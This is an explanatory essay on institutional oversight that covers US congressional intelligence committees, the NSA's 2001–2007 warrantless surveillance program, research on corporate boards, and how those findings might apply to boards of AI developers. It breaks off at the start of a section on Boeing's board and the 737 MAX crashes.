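The dispute lasted almost four years and included one presidential veto. The 1991 compromise kept the phrase "in a timely fashion" in the law. An accompanying report recorded the president's commitment to give notice "within a few days", and said that a president who waited longer would have to claim a constitutional power to do so. The committees denied that any such power existed but accepted that only the courts could settle the question.

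Congress did get firmer rules on paperwork. Findings must be in writing, can't approve something that has already happened, and must identify any outside parties involved. If an emergency leaves no time to write a finding, the president has 48 hours to put the decision in writing, but the law sets no fixed number of hours for telling Congress.

### Routine notification after Guatemala

The committees can also miss important information when nobody intends to hide it. In 1991 the CIA learned of an allegation that one of its sources in the Guatemalan military had been involved in the death of an American the year before. Investigators later found no evidence that the source was responsible. The CIA failed to tell the committees about the allegation for four years, despite several opportunities to do so. A White House oversight board concluded that the failure was inadvertent.

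Before 1996, CIA officials decided case by case what to tell Congress. From that year, each part of the agency had to review its operations regularly for problems that the committees might need to know about and send the results to the director, who made the final decision on what to report. The committees then received far more notices. John Moseman, who had managed the CIA's relations with Congress, said the written record also made it harder for the committees to complain later that nobody had told them about a problem. A committee that gets many more notices therefore needs enough staff to read them and pick out the ones that matter.

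### The Senate's study of CIA detention

The Senate committee's investigation of CIA detention tested how much staff can find by reading an agency's records themselves. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used waterboarding and other harsh methods on some of them. It told only the Senate committee's leaders about these methods until September 2006, when it briefed the other members a few hours before President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the program.

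In December 2007 the press revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee read the cables about the taped sessions and found that the treatment had been much harsher than the CIA had described. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the CIA's whole detention and interrogation program. Its staff worked through more than six million pages of CIA records, and in December 2012 the committee approved a report of more than 6,000 pages by 9 votes to 6. It published a summary two years later.

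The *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) compared the agency's internal records with what it had told Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told the committee that the program had held fewer than 100 people, but staff counted at least 119. They also checked 20 prominent cases in which the CIA credited harsh interrogation with a counterterrorism success, and found fundamental errors in all 20.

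In its reply, the CIA accepted that it had managed the program badly, particularly at the start, and that some of its statements had been wrong, but it denied that it had systematically misled anyone. It maintained that detainees who went through harsh interrogation had provided useful intelligence, though it said nobody could know whether other methods would have produced the same information.

Republican staff had withdrawn from the investigation in 2009. Six Republican senators published a dissent that defended the program's value and objected that the investigators had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. The Democratic majority answered that a criminal investigation had made interviews impractical and staff had used records of interviews from earlier inquiries. The dissenters pointed out that the criminal investigation had ended before the committee approved the report.

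The lack of interviews weakens some of the study's conclusions more than others. Documents are enough to show that the CIA gave the committee the wrong number of detainees, but they are less reliable evidence of whether the officials who prepared the briefing knew the number was wrong.

Even this investigation depended on the CIA for access. Staff read the records in a CIA facility, on a computer network the agency had set up. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network, and the director, John Brennan, apologized.

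The study also took almost four years, and President Barack Obama had ended the program before the full investigation began. Staff with access to original records can uncover what years of briefings left out, but they would have to start much earlier to affect a program that changes every month.

### The dispute over the committees' record

The political scientist Loch Johnson, who worked for the Church Committee, argues that shocks drive intelligence oversight. Most members pay modest attention until a scandal or major failure reaches the news. Then they investigate energetically, pass reforms and gradually lose interest. An observer quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018) counts five such shocks: the abuses the Church Committee investigated, Iran-Contra, the exposure of the CIA officer Aldrich Ames as a Soviet spy, the September 11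 attacks, and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

The history of the committees' rules fits this pattern fairly well. The Casey Accords, the inspector general law, the 1991 rules on findings and the 1996 notification system each followed a failure. The duty to keep the committees informed is an exception, because Congress made it law in 1980 after several years of fairly smooth cooperation.

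Amy Zegart puts more of the blame on how Congress organizes itself. In *The Domestic Politics of Irrational Intelligence Oversight* (2011), she argues that legislators have kept the intelligence committees weak by limiting their expertise and their power over budgets. Voters seldom reward members for mastering a secret subject, and members of other committees don't want to give up their own authority over spending.

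Term limits were one obstacle to expertise. Snider found that members often had to leave just as they were becoming effective, and that staff turned over with them. The Senate abolished its limit in 2004, but the House still had an eight-year limit in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service. The argument for a limit is that long-serving members may become too friendly with the agencies, as the CIA's early overseers did. Permanent staff can preserve some of the knowledge lost when members leave, if new chairmen keep the staff on.

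A 1984 dispute supports Zegart's argument about budgets. Charles Wilson, a Texas congressman, wanted to send Afghan rebels an antiaircraft gun that the CIA considered unsuitable. Wilson wasn't on the House intelligence committee, but he sat on the appropriations subcommittee that funded the CIA, and that subcommittee added $40 million, mostly for the guns. The intelligence committees had already authorized a smaller amount, so they had to approve the extra money afterward.

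The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" in 2004. It recommended either a single joint committee or intelligence committees that could both authorize and appropriate money. Congress adopted neither proposal. *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (Halchin and Kaiser, 2012) reports that a group led by the commission's former chairmen still considered oversight dysfunctional in 2011. Congress had made smaller changes by then, including a 2010 law that created an inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a whole and clarified the authority of Congress's own auditors to examine them.

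Defenders of the existing system see some value in the overlap that critics complain about. Two separate committees can check each other's work, and members who also serve on the armed services or foreign affairs committees bring useful knowledge. A joint committee would be simpler, but if it became too close to the agencies, Congress would have no second committee to notice.

Snider is more positive than Johnson or Zegart about what the committees have achieved. In Snider's account, the CIA went from having hardly any congressional oversight to being perhaps the most closely examined agency in the executive branch. Although the committees can't veto a covert action, most administrations back down if the members remain opposed after a full discussion. Presidents want Congress on their side if an operation fails, and they need it to approve funding if the operation lasts more than a year.

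In 1988, for example, the Senate committee voted 13 to 1 to ask Reagan to withdraw a finding aimed at removing Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, because the operation might lead to his assassination. The administration promised to warn Noriega if it learned that groups working with the CIA planned to kill him. After a coup against Noriega failed the following year, the White House blamed the committee for limiting what the administration could do. Its chairman replied that the committee had provided all the money and authority the administration asked for. Whoever was right, the committee had clearly influenced the administration's plans.

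The favorable findings call for some caution because Snider had worked for both the Senate committee and the CIA, and he relied heavily on CIA records and interviews with CIA officials without seeking access to the committees' own files. But the public record probably makes the committees look worse than they are, because a scandal produces hearings and reports, while an operation that a president quietly drops after members object may stay classified for decades.

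## The warrantless surveillance program of 2001 to 2007

In October 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, began a secret surveillance program inside the United States without court orders. President George W. Bush's authorization expired about every 45 days, so officials reviewed the program twice as often as a quarterly board would. For nearly two years, they renewed it without noticing serious faults in its legal basis. A new lawyer found the faults within about three months of his predecessor's departure.

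### What the program collected

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required the government to get an order from a special court before eavesdropping inside the country for intelligence purposes. After the September 11 attacks, Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, told the White House that this process was too slow. David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, drafted an authorization to bypass it, and President Bush signed it on October 4.

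The main public account is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of the Inspectors General, 2009), which Congress ordered from the internal watchdogs of five agencies. They also wrote a longer classified version, which the government partly released in 2015.

The NSA intercepted international phone calls and emails when it had reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. It also collected metadata in bulk. For a phone call, this meant the two numbers and the date, time and duration, but not what anyone said. Analysts started with a suspect's number and looked up whom the suspect had called, and then whom those people had called. In 2006 the NSA estimated that its analysts would see only about one in four million of the phone records it held.

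### How each renewal worked

Bush signed 43 authorizations between October 2001 and December 2006. Before each one, CIA analysts wrote a memo on the current terrorist threat. At first they did not know what the memos were for. John Moseman, then chief of staff to the CIA's director, added a closing paragraph that the White House had originally supplied. It stated that terrorists could and would attack the United States again, and recommended that the president authorize the surveillance.

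CIA lawyers then checked whether the memo made a compelling case for renewal. If it didn't, they asked the analysts for more information about threats. The CIA's director or his deputy signed the memo every time, and the defense secretary signed it too. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, considered whether the threat was still serious enough to make warrantless searches constitutionally reasonable. The attorney general certified the authorization's "form and legality", and the president signed it.

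Steven Bradbury, a later head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told the inspectors general that the main purpose of the renewals was to review the program's value and effectiveness frequently. But the memos did not routinely assess whether the program had helped against earlier threats. Other intelligence offices took over drafting the memos in 2003. Their staff called the documents "scary memos" and understood that the program would probably continue if a memo identified a threat.

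The memos may well have been accurate. Analysts called the evidence of a continuing al-Qaeda threat overwhelming, and one inspector general found the later drafting process reasonable. But evidence of a serious threat did not show that the program was useful or lawful.

### One lawyer's opinion

John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the first legal opinion on the program almost a month after it began. He argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches that protect national security. Yoo acknowledged in the opinion that it had not gone through his office's usual editing and review.

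The White House decided who could know about the program. Until Yoo left in May 2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI had access: Yoo, Attorney General John Ashcroft, and James Baker, the department's counsel for intelligence policy. Yoo's supervisor didn't know about the program. Ashcroft certified the first authorization on the day he learned of the program. He later asked for access for his deputy and his chief of staff, but the White House refused.

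The NSA's lawyers could not read the opinion either. According to a 2009 draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, Addington refused to show it to the agency's general counsel but read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone line. Addington also refused the NSA's inspector general, who learned of the program only in August 2002. The general counsel and the inspector general both said they could still oversee the program properly because they had judged its legality for themselves, though the inspector general found the secrecy "odd".

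The restrictions left each reviewer relying on someone else. Hayden took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the program was lawful, and Ashcroft relied on Yoo. But Yoo had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, and the NSA lawyers who might have noticed could not see what he had written. Ashcroft wrote in 2004 that he had misunderstood those activities while he was certifying the program.

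### The Gang of Eight and the Gang of Four

Presidents normally have to keep both intelligence committees informed, but they sometimes tell only a few leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013) describes two ways of doing this.

| | Gang of Eight | Gang of Four |
|---|---|---|
| Who is told | The chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, and both parties' leaders in each chamber | Only the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee |
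| Subject | Especially sensitive covert actions | Other especially sensitive activities, mostly intelligence collection |
| Basis | A 1980 law | Custom |
| Reasons for limiting notice | The president must state them | No formal requirement |
| When the full committees get access | Within 180 days, unless the president gives reasons for a longer delay (since 2010) | No fixed deadline |

The Gang of Eight procedure followed President Jimmy Carter's attempts to rescue American hostages from Iran. Carter had not told the Senate committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, in advance. Bayh was furious and suggested that future presidents tell at least a handful of members.

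Gang of Four briefings are usually oral. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained in 2006 that members at restricted briefings could not take notes, ask their lawyers for advice or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired that committee, said he could not bring a lawyer or a subject expert.

These limits came mostly from the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service found that arguably nothing in the law stopped the leaders from telling the rest of their committees, and Bayh had sometimes done so in the 1970s.

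Hayden first briefed the two committees' four leaders on the NSA program on October 25, 2001. Before the New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, he and other officials held 17 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, about one every three months. Even the group of eight was probably too small an audience. Cumming (2006), in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence Activities*, concluded that the program looked like intelligence collection rather than covert action, in which case the law appeared to require the president to inform the full committees, with a possible exception to protect sources and methods.

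### Senator Rockefeller's letter

Jay Rockefeller became the Senate committee's senior Democrat in January 2003, but his staff told UPI (2005) that he first heard about the program on July 17. He wrote to Cheney by hand the same day. In the letter, quoted by Media Matters (2006), he said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. Because he could not consult staff or counsel on his own, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. A timeline published by the EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the journalist James Risen as finding no evidence that Cheney replied.

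The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, had also attended the briefing. After Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, Roberts told reporters he was "puzzled" by it and disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned, according to The Washington Times (2005). The letter records Rockefeller's doubts at the time, whatever he said at the briefing.

Senator Jay Rockefeller was right that he needed a lawyer. In August 2003, a few weeks after he wrote to Vice President Cheney, a Justice Department lawyer who had read John Yoo's opinions on the program told Attorney General Ashcroft that their legal analysis had problems.

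### The dispute of March 2004

That lawyer was Patrick Philbin, whom the White House had chosen to replace Yoo as Ashcroft's adviser on the program. He noticed that Yoo had not mentioned a section of the 1978 law that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. This limit made it hard to argue that the law did not apply in wartime.

Philbin persuaded Addington to give Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, access to the program. Goldsmith then requested access for James Comey, the deputy attorney general, and got it in early 2004 after weeks of resistance. While they worked on a new analysis, Philbin and Goldsmith advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the renewals.

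Early in March the three concluded that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing and so could not justify it. Ashcroft agreed with their concerns on March 4, but he was hospitalized that day with a serious illness, leaving Comey as acting attorney general. The authorization was due to expire on March 11. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, asked for a 30-day extension, but Goldsmith refused to recommend one. Cheney warned Comey that he would put thousands of lives at risk.

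On March 10 Cheney and other officials briefed the Gang of Eight in the White House Situation Room. They invited no one from the Justice Department, so the leaders heard only one side of a legal dispute. Gonzales later said the leaders had agreed that the program should continue, but Rockefeller and two other Democrats who were there denied it.

That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, took the new authorization to Ashcroft's hospital bed. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. According to Comey, Ashcroft described his legal objections and then said Comey was now the attorney general. Gonzales and Card left after five minutes.

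Bush signed the renewal the next morning with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. The law did not require the Justice Department's signature, so the department could not block the program by refusing to sign. But Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, prepared to resign and to withdraw the FBI from the program. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush on March 12. Bush's staff had known about the department's concerns for weeks, but Comey thought they had not fully informed the president.

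Comey put his advice in writing on March 16. Gonzales replied that President Bush had already settled the legal question, but the next day Bush decided to stop or change the activities that the department could not support.

### What changed afterward

The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk on March 26, according to a draft report by its inspector general quoted in the emptywheel blog post *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013). The rest of the program continued. In May, Goldsmith and Philbin completed a 108-page opinion on the whole program, after the NSA had read and commented on a draft. They relied mainly on a different argument, that Congress had permitted targeted surveillance of al-Qaeda when it authorized military force after September 11.

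In July 2004 the surveillance court allowed the NSA to resume collecting internet metadata under conditions the court set. Bulk collection of phone records came under court orders in 2006, and the last presidential authorization expired in February 2007.

The full intelligence committees did not receive their first briefing until May 2006, five months after the press revealed the program, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given* (2006). Bush had just nominated Hayden to lead the CIA, and Roberts insisted that every member of the Senate committee know about the program before his confirmation hearing.

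### The argument over restricted briefings

Supporters of restricted briefings say that telling fewer people lowers the risk of a leak that could expose an operation or get people killed. They also argue that the leaders who attend can still take objections to the president or try to cut off a program's money. Hayden told the inspectors general that he answered questions for as long as members had them, and that nobody at the briefings ever suggested stopping the program.

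Critics reply that members who can't consult experts may not know what to object to. The Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration* (2009) notes that some of the leaders denied having had a real chance to disapprove. In *Turf Wars*, Block (2020) argues that leaders in these briefings are told about a program but not asked to approve it, and that they have too little time to investigate it alone. Cutting off funding is also hard, because a leader would need votes from colleagues who were not allowed to know what they were voting on.

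The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit briefings about a rescue mission that will be over in days, but a much weaker one for a program that lasted more than five years. Hayden explained the first authorization to 80 or 90 people in an NSA conference room, and by January 2007 nearly 3,000 people had been briefed. Briefing a few cleared lawyers for the committees would have added little to the risk of a leak.

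### Review intervals and expertise

Yoo's first opinion is dated November 2, 2001, the day Bush signed the second authorization, so the next renewal was a full 45 days away. If the reviewers had had a 50% chance of spotting the opinion's faults at each renewal, they would have needed two renewals on average, or about 90 days. It actually took 21 months, or about 14 renewals. Monthly renewals would probably not have helped, because the same few people would have been relying on the same opinion.

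Yoo was an expert, with more national security experience than any other deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel. The office normally requires a qualified colleague to check a lawyer's work, but Yoo had none. The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on a single lawyer. Yoo's work was checked only after he left and someone else had to take over his files. A board could arrange such checks by regularly giving a second expert the original documents.

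The short interval between authorizations did help once qualified lawyers had access to the program. Because the authorization was about to expire in March 2004, the White House had to ask for the Justice Department's support and could not leave the dispute unresolved. Even so, the White House changed the program only because officials threatened to resign.

The surveillance court later renewed its own orders only about every 90 days, but it could refuse to renew them. It tightened the rules for searching the internet metadata and required a log of every search. When the Justice Department reported that some collection had been unauthorized, the court formally found that the NSA had violated its own proposed limits.

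The court still depended on the NSA for facts. The agency had told the court that every phone number on a list used to scan incoming records had met the required standard of suspicion. In January 2009, more than two and a half years after the first order for phone records, the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had never checked most of the numbers against that standard.

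## What studies of company boards have found

The intelligence committees and the surveillance program are individual cases, but thousands of companies have boards, so researchers can compare many boards. New rules about who may sit on a board have also created something close to an experiment. The results suggest that outside directors help when they can easily find out what is going on in the company, and may do harm when they can't.

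### Why outside directors depend on the chief executive

Outside directors do not work for the company. Wayne Guay, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Knowledge at Wharton that most have demanding jobs elsewhere and spend only four to six days a year on the company. They learn about the business mainly from meetings where managers present budgets and proposals.

Guay thinks this arrangement is usually reasonable. But managers who are manipulating the accounts will not tell the board, so directors get the least help when they need it most. His colleague Christopher Armstrong gives the example of a board deciding whether to fire the chief executive, who is also its main source of information.

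### The friendly board

A strict board may make this problem worse, as Aghion and Tirole's model suggests. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) starts from the fact that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. The chief executive likes advice but dislikes interference, and the same information makes the board better at advising and at interfering.

In the model, shareholders first choose how independent the board is, on a scale *I* that runs up to 1. The chief executive then learns which set of projects is worth investigating. The directors have time to investigate only one set, so they learn nothing useful unless they know which one to pick. Sometimes they already know. If they don't, the chief executive decides whether to tell them.

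The board then tries to take over the decision, and a more independent board tries harder. If it succeeds, it chooses the project it thinks best for shareholders, and the chief executive loses the value he places on being in control, *b*. If it fails, it can only advise him, and he chooses a project that differs from the shareholders' ideal by *g*. The board slants its advice to push him toward what shareholders want. He knows this, so he learns from the advice only the range in which the best project lies.

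Let *V* be the variance that remains in the chief executive's estimate of the best project after an informed board has advised him. Without useful advice it is 1/12. An informed board takes control with probability *I*(*V* + *g*²) and an uninformed one with probability *Ig*², so telling the board raises his chance of being overruled by *IV*. He tells the board if:

1/12 − *V* ≥ *IV*(*b* − *V*)

The left side is his gain from better advice, and the right side is the added chance of losing control multiplied by how much worse off that would leave him. That loss is slightly less than *b* because an informed board avoids mistakes he might have made.

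Suppose that *g* is 0.05, which makes *V* about 0.016, and that *b* is 8.5. The chief executive will then confide in any board with an *I* of up to about 0.5. A board at that level takes control 0.9% of the time. He tells a fully independent board nothing, and if it can't find the information elsewhere, it takes control only 0.25% of the time. The less independent board learns more, gives better advice and takes control more than three times as often. The percentages are low because of how the model scales costs, so only the comparison matters.

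Shareholders don't always want a friendly board. A chief executive who places little value on control will share information even with a fully independent board. If he values control very highly, and directors have a fair chance of learning the facts without him, shareholders do better with a fully independent board, even though he will tell it nothing.

Some European countries, including Germany, separate the roles of advising and supervising the chief executive. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive tells a management board everything because it can only advise, while a supervisory board can be as strict as shareholders like. But the supervisory board often doesn't get the information the management board has. Adams and Ferreira find this separation worthwhile only when the chief executive cares a great deal about control. They see the audit committees of American and British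 boards, which check a company's accounts, as a partial version of the same idea.

Evidence from actual boards gives less support to friendliness. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) describes research by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim on Fortune 100 companies between 1996 and 2005. Under US rules, directors are independent if they have no significant financial or family ties to the company or its executives. Hwang and Kim also checked whether directors shared a background with the chief executive, such as the same university, home region or military service, and treated two or more such ties as a sign of social dependence.

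Hwang and Kim found that boards that were only officially independent did not pay chief executives significantly less than other boards. Boards with a majority of directors who were also socially independent paid them $3.3 million less on average, against an average of $12.8 million in the sample. The extra pay associated with social ties also predicted worse company performance afterward, which suggests weak monitoring rather than valuable collaboration. But Hwang and Kim could not observe what chief executives told their boards, so their results do not test the central claim of Adams and Ferreira's model.

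### When insiders should decide

Boards can also leave some decisions to those who know most. Harris and Raviv (2005), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, ask whether insiders (directors who work for the company) or outsiders should control decisions such as how much to invest. Each group may know things the other doesn't, and insiders want to invest more than is best for shareholders. The group in control can make the decision or delegate it, so here too formal authority may differ from real authority.

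For example, suppose the right investment could be any amount from 0 to 12 units, all equally likely, and only insiders know which. Insiders always want 2 units too many, and the loss from a mistake is the square of its size. Outsiders who decide without any help lose 12 on average. Insiders won't reveal the exact figure, because they would gain by exaggerating it, but they can credibly give a rough indication that cuts the average loss to 7. Letting insiders decide reduces the loss to 2², or 4, so the outsiders should delegate. If insiders wanted 4 units too many, outsiders could not trust even a rough indication. They should then decide for themselves, because their average loss would be 12, compared with 16 if they delegated.

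Harris and Raviv find that insiders should control the board when their information is far more important than the outsiders', most clearly when it is more than six times as important. Outsiders should usually control the board when the two groups' information is about equally important. Adding outsiders makes it more likely that someone will do the necessary research, but each outsider has less reason to do it if a colleague might.

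Outsiders can sometimes prevent bad decisions even when they have no information about the projects they are judging. Harris and Raviv describe experiments by Gillette and colleagues in which insiders knew which projects were worthwhile but wanted all of them to go ahead. Outsiders had no information but could veto any project. The average project lost money, yet in the vast majority of cases the group accepted only the good projects. Harris and Raviv suspect that outsiders would have approved everything if the average project had been profitable.

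### What happened when the rules changed

Some companies have had major failures despite having mostly independent directors. Eleven of the 14 directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, were independent. Researchers have also struggled to find any average effect of independent directors on company performance, partly because companies in trouble may appoint more of them.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, largely avoided this problem by studying companies that had to change their boards. Between 1999 and 2003, new stock exchange rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate governance, required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors. The exchanges then required a majority of the full board to be independent. Only some companies already met these standards in 2000. Duchin and colleagues used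 this difference to isolate the changes in board membership caused by the rules, and compared companies' performance in 2000 and 2005.

Duchin and colleagues also estimated how hard each company was for outsiders to understand, which they called its information cost. They combined three measures based on financial analysts' published earnings forecasts into an index. A company had a high information cost if few analysts followed it, if their forecasts differed widely, or if the forecasts were far from the actual results.

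On average, adding independent directors had no significant effect. But this average concealed opposite effects at companies with low and high information costs. Tung gives the changes associated with a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors:

| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies with the lowest information costs | Quarter with the highest information costs |
|---|---|---|
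| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the cost of replacing assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

The losses at hard-to-understand companies suggest that making a board more independent can do harm. Directors with real power and poor information can block good plans as well as bad ones.

Tung points out that analysts' difficulties are only a rough guide to directors', because directors can see much more. Managers also influence the measure, since they choose how much guidance to give analysts. In Japan, Morikawa found that a rapid increase in outside directors had no significant short-run effect on profitability or productivity, which gives some support to the finding of no average effect.

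Directors' expertise did not explain the American results. Duchin and colleagues took account of whether directors had financial expertise, worked in universities, or were executives or consultants elsewhere, and none of these factors had a significant effect on performance. But these categories are broad, and specific skills may matter more when they fit the job. Adams and Ferreira cite a study in which share prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts to their audit committees, but not when they appointed other financial experts. By analogy, someone who can read a model's safety evaluations might be more useful on a safety committee than someone with general technology experience.

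### Whether independent boards make companies more open

Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that managers will sometimes tell independent boards less. Some research has found greater information asymmetry at companies with more independent boards, but Armstrong, Core and Guay found evidence that independence can make a company more transparent.

In *The Effect of Board Independence on Information Asymmetry*, Goh, Lee and colleagues (2016) used the exchanges' 2003 rules in much the same way as Duchin and colleagues. Their main result concerns the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share. The part of this gap that protects traders against dealing with someone who knows more than they do shrank at companies that had to add independent directors.

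Goh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method and looked for the reasons. Companies with more independent boards published forecasts more often and attracted more analysts. Analysts accounted for 55.5% to 96.9% of the improvement that came through these two channels.

These findings are compatible with the friendly board model, because they concern differences in what investors know. A company could publish better forecasts while its chief executive told the board less in private. But the findings show that directors can improve their own sources of information. Guay told Knowledge at Wharton that independent directors try to get better information once they join a board, though they may fail if the company is too hard to understand. He recommends ensuring that enough other people, such as auditors, analysts and lenders, also examine the company, because they may find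 what managers would rather hide.

### When the information gap is useful

Brennan, Kirwan and Redmond (2016), in *Accountability processes in boardrooms*, argue that a board cannot be effective without information asymmetry between managers and directors, so directors would not necessarily do better if they knew everything managers know.

According to an article in Board Agenda, managers learn from direct experience, and much of what they know is hard to put into words. Directors get a processed version of this knowledge in papers and presentations. When directors ask questions, managers have to explain and justify judgments they might otherwise have left unstated. Directors who already knew all the answers would have no important questions to ask.

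This is a good argument against trying to turn directors into managers, but it assumes that managers answer honestly and that directors know enough to ask. In an earlier article, *How Much Should Boards Know*, two of the same researchers observed that when corporate governance fails, the outside directors almost always turn out not to have known what was going on (Brennan and Redmond, 2013). It can be useful for directors not to know how engineers fixed a fault, but they need to know that the fault occurred.

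### What directors do in meetings

Most researchers infer what boards do from public information. For *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) instead read the detailed minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. Each company's minutes covered one year and recorded what everyone said. In their 2011 working paper, they counted 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, with 1,037 decisions and 1,422 updates that required no decision.

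The boards disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or partly, in only 2.5% of decisions. In 99% of cases they had just one option to consider. They asked for more information or a further update on 8% of the issues discussed, and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. Because each meeting covered several issues, boards did at least one of these things, or declined to follow the chief executive's recommendation, in 63% of meetings.

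A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that directors were too compliant, because they and management may have settled their differences before the vote. In one case, directors wanted to cut the annual budget substantially. The chief executive said this would come close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the original budget. At another company, the chief executive chose a major new business partner and updated the board afterward. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

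One chief executive was good at launching projects but poor at running the company day to day. He regularly reported operating figures to the board until they became so bad that he stopped. The directors took many months to agree that he was wrong for the job. Directors can notice when a regular figure disappears, which is a good reason to ask for the same measurements at every meeting.

The minutes don't show what directors and managers said to each other outside the boardroom. The companies were also unusual, since the government owned nine of them outright and ministers appointed the directors. But Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach note that directors of large public companies have described similar behavior in interviews.

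### Whether more meetings help

There is much less evidence on meeting frequency than on board independence. *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion* (2022) found that only a handful of studies had used the overall number of meetings to examine how boards work, partly because companies disclose little about their meetings.

The best-known study, *Board meeting frequency and firm performance* (Vafeas, 1999), covers 307 companies from 1990 to 1994. Companies whose boards met more often had lower market values, but Vafeas found that this was because boards met more often after the company's share price fell.

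Suppose 100 similar companies each hold six board meetings a year. Twenty of them run into trouble, lose value and add four meetings each. Frequent meetings would then be correlated with low value, even if every added meeting helped.

Vafeas also found that operating performance improved after years of unusually high board activity. The meetings may have helped, but companies often recover somewhat after an exceptionally bad year anyway. *The Impact of Corporate Board Meetings on Corporate Performance in South Africa* (Ntim and Osei, 2011) found that more frequent meetings went with better performance at 169 companies between 2002 and 2007. This correlation does not establish that the meetings helped either, because it does not show which came first.

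The number of meetings is also a crude measure of effort. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* stresses that committee work matters and suggests that comparisons between companies may need to account for how many directors attend. A convincing test would need a change that made boards meet more often for reasons unrelated to performance, just as the listing rules made boards more independent. Without such a test, these correlations are weak grounds for telling a board to meet monthly instead of quarterly.

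### How far the findings apply to AI

Most of these studies measure success by profits or share prices. A board that delays an unsafe AI model may reduce both and still be doing its job, so the return-on-assets figures can't show whether independent directors make an AI developer safer. Duchin and colleagues also compared results five years apart, but an AI program can change substantially in a few months.

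The evidence on companies that are hard for outsiders to learn about doesn't by itself show that AI developers should have fewer outside directors. Analysts might predict a developer's earnings quite accurately while knowing almost nothing about the models it uses internally. For safety, it matters more whether directors can see test results, incident records and the work of outside evaluators. If they can't, appointing more outsiders probably won't help much.

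The friendly board model may also be less useful for AI safety than for business strategy. It relies on the chief executive wanting the board's advice enough to risk interference. Directors may have valuable advice about financing or regulation, but he can get that without telling them about a fault in the company's monitoring of its AI models. If they have no useful advice on the fault itself, he gains nothing by telling them about it. A chief executive who values control would then keep quiet however friendly the board was, unless a rule required him to report the fault or someone else could tell the directors.

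## Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Before October 2018, Boeing's managers had no standing duty to tell the board about safety problems, and no group of directors was responsible for asking about them. Two 737 MAXs then crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The board created a safety committee, and it had been working for more than four years when a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

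The most detailed account of what the directors knew is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), a ruling on whether a shareholder lawsuit could go ahead. At this early pleading stage, the judge must accept specific allegations as true and draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favor. The shareholders took many of their allegations from Boeing's own board papers and emails, but the case settled before a trial could test them. The account of the board's conduct before and between the crashes therefore consists of allegations, while official investigators established how the crashes happened.

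### What reached the directors before the first crash

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could make it force the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

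The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that none of the board's several standing committees was responsible for airplane safety and that none of their charters mentioned it. The audit committee oversaw risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. The full board did not regularly set aside time for safety. Managers occasionally sent it reports that mentioned safety, mostly to give favorable news or as part of a discussion of strategy.

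Boeing had internal groups that reviewed safety problems, but neither they nor employees with concerns had a channel to the board. In June 2018, for example, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged the head of the program to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes.

### From Lion Air to Ethiopian Airlines

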